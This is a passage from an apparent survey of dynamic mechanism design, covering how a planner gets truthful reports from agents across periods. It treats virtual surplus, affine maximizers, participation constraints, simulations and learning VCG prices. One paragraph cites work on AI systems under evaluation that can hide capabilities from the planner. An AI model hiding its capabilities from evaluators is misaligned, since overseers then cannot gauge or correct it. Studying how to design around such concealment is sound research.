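Suppose the agent's type $\theta_t$ is the value it gets from an action in period $t$. The first type is uniform between 0 and 1, and half of each type carries over to the next period. For an agent who starts at 0.6, the planner deducts 0.4 from the joint value of acting in the first period, 0.2 in the second and 0.1 in the third. As the agent's early advantage fades, the plan approaches the jointly best one. An agent who starts at 1 faces no deduction.

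The same thing happens if we add a second period to the high-low example. Suppose the state stays the same with probability $\rho$, and the agent can leave after seeing the first state. In period 1 the planner again acts only in the high state. If the agent reports "high" in period 1, the planner also acts in period 2 regardless of the state, for a fee that the agent pays in advance.

After a first report of "low", the planner always acts if the second state is high. Acting in the low state too would add a joint value of 2 with probability $\rho$. But an agent who started high and reported "low" would reach a high second state with probability $2\rho-1$ higher than an honest agent would, and would gain 9 there. The planner therefore acts in both states only if $2\rho>9(2\rho-1)$, or $\rho<9/16$.

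| Probability that the state stays the same | Planner's best total over two periods |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 21 |
| 3/4 | 20.25 |
| 1 | 20 |

At $\rho=1/2$ the agent knows nothing useful about period 2 when it joins, so the planner collects the whole joint value of that period, 11. If the agent had to decide whether to join before seeing the first state, the planner would get 22.

At the other extreme, in the machine example, the operator values a service equally in both conditions, so it earns nothing from knowing the condition, and the planner collects the full joint value of 5.5.

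The approach of Pavan and colleagues needs conditions that Zhang and Conitzer's program does not. Types must be single numbers on a continuous scale, and the agent's values must vary smoothly with them. As with the first-order approach, the planner also has to check afterward that the agent cannot gain from large lies. This holds, for example, if higher reports lead to more of the action in every period. If the check fails, the maximum is only an upper bound on what the planner can get. But the method gives a formula for the plan, covers several agents and does not grow with the number of possible histories.

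*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) adapts virtual surplus to agents that can hide a capability but cannot fake one they lack, and that take actions the planner cannot see. The motivating case is AI systems under evaluation. Because the agent cannot exaggerate, the truthful report may be at the edge of the set of reports it can make. The envelope formula then no longer holds exactly, and Tian adds a correction. Hidden actions reduce the set of plans the planner can carry out rather than adding another deduction, so even an agent with the highest starting type may face a distorted plan.

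### Searching among affine maximizers

When private information is more than a single number, there is usually no formula for the plan that brings in the most revenue. Curry, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings*, instead search within a class of mechanisms that are always truthful. In their model, the planner sees the state of the decision process, and several agents each report their whole reward function once, at the start.

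An affine maximizer gives each agent $i$ a weight $w_i$ and each state and action a bonus $b(s,a)$, which Curry and colleagues call a boost. The planner then follows the policy that maximizes the expected sum of

$$\sum_i w_i\,r_i(s,a)+b(s,a),$$

where $r_i$ is agent $i$'s reported reward. Each agent pays for the amount by which it reduces the rest of this sum, divided by its own weight. With equal weights and no boosts, this is the usual charge for an agent's effect on the others. Truth-telling is optimal for the same reason as before, and an agent never expects to lose by taking part.

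Boosts let the planner raise money by withholding items. Suppose there is one buyer and one item, and keeping the item carries a boost of 0.5. The planner sells only if the buyer reports a value above 0.5, and the buyer then pays 0.5, the boost lost by selling, so the boost works like a minimum price.

The planner searches for the weights and boosts that bring in the most revenue, solving an ordinary decision process for each choice it tries. A small change in a boost can abruptly change the best policy, so the revenue from a particular set of reports has no useful slope. Curry and colleagues prove that revenue averaged over the possible reports has a slope almost everywhere, which allows a gradient search. This search finds local optima, which may not be the best mechanisms in the class.

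They tested the search on sequences of sales in which each buyer wants one item and values it uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Buyers | Items | Revenue without weights or boosts | Best revenue found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.678 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.800 | 0.878 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.000 | 1.008 |

Two buyers do not compete for two items, so neither affects the other and neither pays. A fixed price of 0.5 per item would earn 0.5, and the search earns close to that. With five buyers, competition already keeps prices high, so boosts add little. The same method can be used for other goals. When workers reported how long each job would take them, it reduced the time needed to finish all jobs by 2 to 17 percent.

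Affine maximizers cannot help the machine's planner, because a boost can depend only on a state that the planner sees. Where they do apply, a theorem cited by Curry and colleagues gives a reason not to look for other mechanisms. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that if agents may have any preferences over at least three outcomes, only affine maximizers can make honesty the best choice whatever the others report.

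### When the planner sees the state but the agent can leave

A planner who observes the state directly needs no reports, but may still have to persuade the agent to stay. *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* gives the example of a cable network that offers new customers a discount and later raises the price. The later price affects both whether customers sign up and whether they leave when it rises.

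In this problem, both parties see the state, and the agent has no private information. Its only choice is whether to leave for good, which it does whenever its onward utility falls below 0. The horizon is finite, and the planner commits in advance to a policy that may randomize and depend on the whole history.

For example, suppose the planner sees the machine's condition and there are no payments. The operator gets 1 from a service, as before, but now gets −1 from running the machine because the work is hard.

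| What the operator can do | Planner's best value |
|---|---|
| Cannot refuse or leave | 5 |
| Can refuse before anyone knows the machine's condition, then has to stay | 4.5 |
| Can leave in either period | 4.25 |
| Can leave in either period, and the planner is memoryless | 4 |
| Can leave in either period, and the planner cannot randomize | 4 |

In the second row, the planner follows the ordinary plan in period 1 and tosses a coin in period 2 to decide between running and servicing, which requires no memory. With a single constraint on the agent's total, the problem is a constrained Markov decision process, which always has an optimal policy that is memoryless and can be found with an ordinary linear program.

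In the third row, the planner does need memory. The operator of a good machine accepts a run in period 1 only if a service is certain to follow. After servicing a worn machine in period 1, the planner has no such promise to keep. But it cannot use the benefit of that service to offset a certain run in period 2, because the operator would keep the benefit and leave. It therefore tosses a coin between a run and a service in period 2, which gives the operator an expected payoff of 0, just enough to stay. The machine is good in period 2 in both cases, so the planner can tell them apart only by the history.

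Despite this dependence on history, the algorithm finds an exactly optimal policy in polynomial time. Each state has a curve that gives the planner's best onward utility for each amount it might give the agent. These curves can have exponentially many straight pieces, so the algorithm does not compute them in full. It needs only the planner's best onward utility when the agent gets exactly 0, which it finds for each state in turn, from the last to the first.

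To find that value for a state, the algorithm chooses a weight $\lambda$ and uses backward induction to maximize the planner's total plus $\lambda$ times the agent's. If the resulting plan would give the agent less than 0 in some later state, the algorithm replaces the plan from that state on with the one it has already found that gives the agent exactly 0 there. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ if the agent gets less than 0 in the current state and lowers it otherwise. It stops when it has two plans, one on each side of 0, and mixes them so that the agent gets exactly 0. The slopes of a curve's pieces cannot be too close together, so the number of trials grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the input numbers.

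The only memory the policy needs while it runs is $\lambda$. In the machine example, $\lambda$ starts at 0. If the machine is good, the planner has to raise $\lambda$ to at least 1/2 to keep the operator. This weight carries over into period 2, where it makes a service the better choice. If the machine is worn, $\lambda$ stays at 0 until period 2, when the operator would leave if the planner ran the machine. The planner randomizes only at steps where the agent would otherwise leave, and only between two actions.

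The algorithm extends to discounted infinite horizons, where it comes within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best value in time polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. It does not cover agents who can leave and come back. If the policy must be deterministic, the problem is NP-hard, because choosing where to be generous to the agent then resembles the knapsack problem.

Zhang and Conitzer's hardness proof uses an agent who has private information but cannot leave, so the difficulty of long horizons comes from the hidden state, not from the agent's right to leave.

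## Checking a computed plan: simulations and errors in the model

The methods described so far return a mechanism and the value the planner can expect from it if the agent is honest. To judge that value, the planner has to know what it could get in other ways. It also has to make sure that the agent has no reason to lie, even if the model of the process is slightly wrong.

### What to compare a plan with

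Without payments, the value of the best mechanism is between the value of the best blind plan and the observed-state optimum, the value a planner who sees the state could get. A third benchmark is the value of the ordinary plan when the agent misreports the state to its own best advantage.

For the machine, the observed-state optimum is 5, the best mechanism yields 4.5, the best blind plan yields 4, and the ordinary plan yields 3. The best mechanism reaches 90 percent of the observed-state optimum, but the blind plan already reaches 80 percent, so the mechanism closes only half of the gap between the blind plan and the optimum.

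If the horizon is too long to find the best blind plan, the value of any blind plan the planner finds is still a lower bound on what the planner can achieve.

The planner can check the agent's incentives by solving the agent's planning problem against the finished mechanism, which takes little computation if the planner has to remember only a few promises. For larger problems, the planner could train the deviator, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm for finding profitable lies, against the finished mechanism. Any profitable lie it finds is a real flaw, but a failed search does not prove that no profitable lie exists.

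### Simulations with random environments

Zhang and Conitzer compared plans in this way on randomly generated problems without payments. For each step, state and action, they drew the planner's value uniformly between 0 and 1. To get the transition probabilities, they drew a random number for each possible next state and scaled the numbers to add up to 1. The agent's valuation was

$$v^A_t(s,a)=\eta\,v^P_t(s,a)+(1-|\eta|)\,\xi_t(s,a),$$

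where $\xi_t(s,a)$ is another random number between 0 and 1. The parameter $\eta$ measures alignment. At 1 the two valuations are identical, at 0 they are unrelated, and at −1 they are opposed.

Zhang and Conitzer computed the ordinary plan and the optimal mechanism, each for a far-sighted and a myopic agent. They divided the planner's value in each case by the best value achievable when the planner observes the state, and averaged ten runs for each data point. One set of tests had two states, two actions and a varying horizon. The other had two steps and increasing numbers of states and actions.

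In the small environments, the ordinary plan achieved about 75 percent of the observed-state optimum with an opposed agent and about 85 percent with an unrelated one. The optimal mechanisms achieved about 95 percent. In the larger environments, the ordinary plan fell below 20 percent with an opposed agent and to about 50 percent with an unrelated one. The optimal mechanisms achieved about 70 percent with an opposed agent.

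A calculation for a single period gives similar figures and helps to explain them. Suppose the ordinary plan uses $K$ different actions across all states. An opposed agent can then make the planner take the worst of these $K$ actions in the true state. If the best action is worth $m$, the values of the others are uniform between 0 and $m$, and the worst of the $K$ is worth $m/K$ on average. The planner therefore keeps an expected share $\mathbb E[1/K]$ of the best action's value. With two states and two actions, $K$ is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so the share is 75 percent. An agent with an unrelated valuation in effect picks one of the $K$ actions at random, so the planner keeps $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\mathbb E[1/K]$, or 87.5 percent.

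| Plan and agent | One period, 2 states and 2 actions | Simulations, 2 states and 2 actions | One period, 10 states and 10 actions | Simulations, larger environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan, opposed agent | 75% | about 75% | 16% | below 20% |
| Ordinary plan, unrelated agent | 87.5% | about 85% | 58% | about 50% |
| Best blind plan (calculation) or optimal mechanism for an opposed agent (simulations) | 92.5% | about 95% | about 70% | about 70% |

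The last row matters most for interpreting the simulations. With a far-sighted agent at $\eta=-1$, the optimal mechanism is a blind plan. The 95 percent therefore does not show that the planner got useful reports out of an opponent. It shows that in these small environments, knowing the state was worth only about 5 percent of the optimum. (The one-period figure of 92.5 percent assumes equally likely states. With initial probabilities drawn as in the simulations, it rises to about 94.)

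A blind plan's value does not depend on the agent's valuation, so it should be about 95 percent at every other alignment too. A mechanism can therefore gain at most 5 percentage points from the reports in the small environments, compared with about 30 in the larger ones. Taking reports at face value in the small environments can still be much worse than ignoring them.

Zhang and Conitzer also found that the optimal mechanisms' share hardly changed as the horizon grew. The random transitions may partly explain this. With two states, the more likely next state has a probability of only 0.69 on average, so a bad action has little lasting effect, whereas a worn machine stays worn until somebody services it.

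The optimal mechanisms gave the planner similar values for far-sighted and myopic agents, but the gap widened with the horizon. When the valuations were opposed, the myopic agent was better for the planner, because only a far-sighted agent opposes the planner's interests over the whole process. The far-sighted agent was better from an alignment of about −0.25 upward, where the two valuations have a correlation of about −0.32. Even a mildly opposed agent can therefore be worth bargaining with over time, since the planner can give way later on matters the agent cares about more in return for honest reports now.

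The crossover appeared in tests with two states, two actions and ten runs per point, so it may occur at a different point in other environments. Zhang and Conitzer leave open whether it can be derived mathematically. When the valuations were identical and the agent was myopic, the mechanism designed for a myopic agent recovered almost all of what the ordinary plan lost.

### When the transition probabilities are slightly wrong

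All these simulations assume that the planner knows the transition probabilities exactly. In ordinary planning, small errors in these probabilities do little harm. Suppose that there are $T$ steps, that the value at each step lies between 0 and 1, and that the probability the planner's model gives to any set of next states is always within $d$ of the true one. The total value computed for any policy is then off by at most $dT(T-1)/2$, and a planner who optimizes in the wrong model loses at most twice that. With ten steps and $d=0.001$, the loss is at most 0.09 out of a possible 10.

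Mechanisms are more fragile because their incentive constraints often hold with equality. The planner gives an honest agent no more than it has to, which can leave the agent indifferent between telling the truth and some lie. A tiny error can then make the agent prefer the lie.

This has not affected the machine's operator so far, because it values every service equally and so does not care how fast the machine wears out. Suppose instead that servicing a worn machine in period 2 is worth 0 to the operator because the work is so hard, while any other service is still worth 1. The planner believes that running a good machine leaves it good. The best mechanism is then the same as before ("run, then service" after a report of "good", and "service, then run" after "worn"), with the same payoffs of 4.5 and 1.

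In fact, running a good machine wears it out with a small probability $\varepsilon$. The operator of a good machine therefore expects only $1-\varepsilon$ from honesty but still gets 1 by reporting "worn". It lies, so the planner services and then runs every machine and gets 4. If the operator had stayed honest, the error in the model would not have reduced the planner's payoff, because a service in period 2 gives the planner 2 whether the machine is good or worn. The planner loses 0.5 whether $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 or 0.0001.

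A planner who knows that $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.01 can protect itself with little loss of value. After a report of "worn", it services the machine in period 1 with probability 0.99 and then runs it in period 2. Otherwise, it runs the machine in both periods. The operator of a good machine now gets 0.99 by lying, no more than it gets by being honest. The planner's value is $\tfrac12\cdot5+\tfrac12\cdot0.99\cdot4=4.48$.

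Such a margin is not always available. Suppose the planner makes only one decision, with the machine's period 2 values. The operator does not care about services, but it receives 1 if the machine does not break down in the following period. In the planner's model, the risk of a breakdown is 10 percent after either action, whatever the machine's condition. The operator is therefore indifferent between all reports in this model, so the ordinary plan is incentive compatible and worth $\tfrac12\cdot3+\tfrac12\cdot2=2.5$.

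If the true risk after a service is 9.9 percent, the operator prefers a service in both conditions, and the planner has nothing else to offer it. Every incentive-compatible mechanism must then service the machine with the same probability after either report, so an error of 0.001 in the risk is enough to rule out any use of the reports. The best of these mechanisms always services the machine, for a value of 2.

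According to Gan and colleagues, the main obstacle to learning a mechanism from data is that the set of incentive-compatible mechanisms can change abruptly as the estimated model approaches the true one, even though the estimated value of each mechanism changes smoothly.

### Tolerating small gains from lying

Their remedy is to relax the constraint. A mechanism is $\delta$-incentive compatible if lying can't raise the agent's expected total by more than $\delta$. In the breakdown example, lying under the ordinary plan gains the operator at most 0.001. With $\delta = 0.001$, the planner can therefore keep the ordinary plan and its value of 2.5, provided the operator doesn't lie for so small a gain.

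Gan and colleagues apply this to a planner who faces the same process in $N$ successive episodes without knowing the transition probabilities. Their algorithm has two stages.

1. The planner explores. It chooses actions to learn about the process, regardless of their value, until it can estimate each party's total under any mechanism and any response to within $\delta/2$.
2. It computes a nearly optimal $\delta$-incentive-compatible mechanism for the estimated model and uses it in all remaining episodes.

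The relaxation ensures that the planner does not discard the mechanism it would choose if it knew the true model. Under that mechanism, lying gains the agent nothing in the true model. The estimates of the agent's total from honesty and its total from lying are each off by at most $\delta/2$, so lying appears to gain it at most $\delta$, and the mechanism passes the relaxed test. The mechanism the planner picks is then at most $2\delta$ worse per episode than this one if the agent is honest. In the true model, the agent can gain at most $2\delta$ by lying under the picked mechanism.

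Exploration takes about $\zeta/\delta^2$ episodes, where $\zeta$ depends on the size of the problem. The planner's regret, its total shortfall from the best mechanism over all episodes, is therefore of the order of

$$\frac{\zeta}{\delta^2}+N\delta.$$

Choosing $\delta=(\zeta/N)^{1/3}$ balances the two terms and gives a regret of order $\zeta^{1/3}N^{2/3}$. The same bound holds for the agent's regret, which is what the agent gives up by being honest. Gan and colleagues note that this matches a known lower bound for a related persuasion problem.

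The average shortfall per episode falls as $N^{-1/3}$, so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many episodes. The constant can also be large. With $H$ steps and $|\Omega|$ possible combinations of observations, $\zeta=H^5|S|^2|A|^3|\Omega|^2$, which is 31,104 for three steps, two states, two actions and two observations. An accuracy of $\delta=0.1$ then requires about three million exploratory episodes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. This is a worst-case guarantee, and Gan and colleagues note that newer exploration methods reduce the dependence on $H$.

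The result again requires that both parties learn the true state at the end of each step. It also assumes that the agent is honest throughout, including during exploration. Gan and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the agent doesn't know the model either, so it cannot work out which lie would benefit it. That is plausible for a new machine that nobody has run before, but less so when the agent is an operator with years of experience, the sort of person a planner would want to ask.

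The tolerance also applies only to the agent's expected total at the start. If a situation arises with probability $\delta$, a lie that gains the agent 1 in that situation adds only $\delta$ to this total, so it can still pass the test even though an agent in that situation has a strong reason to lie.

A planner does not need to rely on this tolerance if it can pay the agent a share of the planner's realized value, as in the repair by Bollini and colleagues. In the breakdown example, suppose the operator gets 1 percent of the planner's value. With a good machine, the operator gets $0.900+0.03=0.930$ by being honest and $0.901+0.02=0.921$ by lying. With a worn one, it gets 0.921 by being honest and 0.900 by lying. The operator therefore strictly prefers to tell the truth, and the planner keeps 2.475 of its 2.5. Zhang and Conitzer's planner does not have this option because it cannot react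 to its realized value.

### Learning what to charge

Researchers have gone further with the dynamic pivot mechanism, which charges each agent for the loss its presence causes the others. In this work, the planner sees the state, and the agents report how much they value what happens. The planner must learn the best joint plan and the prices to charge.

The prices are the harder part. To charge one agent, the planner must know how well the others would do under the best plan without that agent, which it never carries out. For example, when the three operators with jobs worth 10, 6 and 2 share a technician, the operator with the most valuable job always goes first, so the planner never sees how the other two would do if the technician started with them. Standard learning algorithms concentrate on plans that might be the best, so they collect little evidence about such alternatives.

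Lyu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments*, solve this by exploring widely for about $N^{2/3}$ of the $N$ episodes before setting any prices. The regrets of the group, of each agent and of the seller are then all of order $N^{2/3}$, and the agents' average gain from lying tends to zero. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can keep all of these regrets below that order. The usual regret in comparable learning problems without prices is of order $N^{1/2}$, so having to learn prices slows learning.

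*Pessimism meets VCG* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm for planners that cannot experiment and have only past records. Its shortfall in total value and the possible gain from lying both shrink as $K^{-1/3}$, where $K$ is the number of recorded episodes. These guarantees depend on how well the records cover the relevant plans, including those used only to set prices.

Each price is the difference between two estimates, so the planner must also decide who bears the cost of its uncertainty. In the technician example, the other two operators would get 7 without the first operator and 3.5 with it, so the correct price is 3.5. Suppose the planner can tell from the records only that the first figure is between 6.5 and 7.5 and the second is between 3.3 and 3.7. From these ranges, the price could be anywhere from 2.8 to 4.2. The planner can set a low price to protect the operator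 or a high one to protect the seller. The paper suggests that the seller should bear the cost when it allocates public goods, whereas a company that maximizes profit would rather pass it on.

Both algorithms assume that the process restarts in every episode. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) studies a market that never restarts. The seller changes its policy only at the end of increasingly long phases. It charges nothing at the start of each phase, while the market adjusts to the new policy. It also takes every action in every state with at least a small probability, so that it can keep estimating the value of plans it does not follow.

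Over $N$ rounds the regret is of order $\epsilon N+N^{2/3}$, and the seller can make $\epsilon$ as small as it likes. If it knows $N$ in advance, it can reduce the regret to order $N^{2/3}$. The guarantee that a bidder does not benefit from lying in the long run assumes that the other bidders' strategies do not change over time. The proof also requires that any state can follow any other in a single round with at least some fixed positive probability. The machine does not meet this condition, because it is never worn in the period after it is serviced.

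The setting of Lyu (2024), *Optimal Mechanism Design in Sequential Decision Making Processes*, is closer to Zhang and Conitzer's. There is a single buyer, whose current valuation the seller cannot see. The valuation is drawn from a distribution that depends on a public context, such as the level of demand, and the seller's own sales change that context. For example, an airline that sells cheap tickets early in the year may find fewer buyers later. The seller cannot tell from past sales alone how demand would respond to a different pricing policy, so it has to experiment. Lyu gives an algorithm that learns a mechanism with nearly the highest possible revenue, and the number of interactions it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

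In all of these settings, the planner sees the information it needs to estimate the transition probabilities. If only the operator sees the machine's condition, the planner has to estimate the probabilities from the operator's reports, so the operator can influence the estimates. It could report "worn" after every run and "good" after every service. The planner would conclude that running a machine always wears it out, and would then service every machine it had run in period 1.
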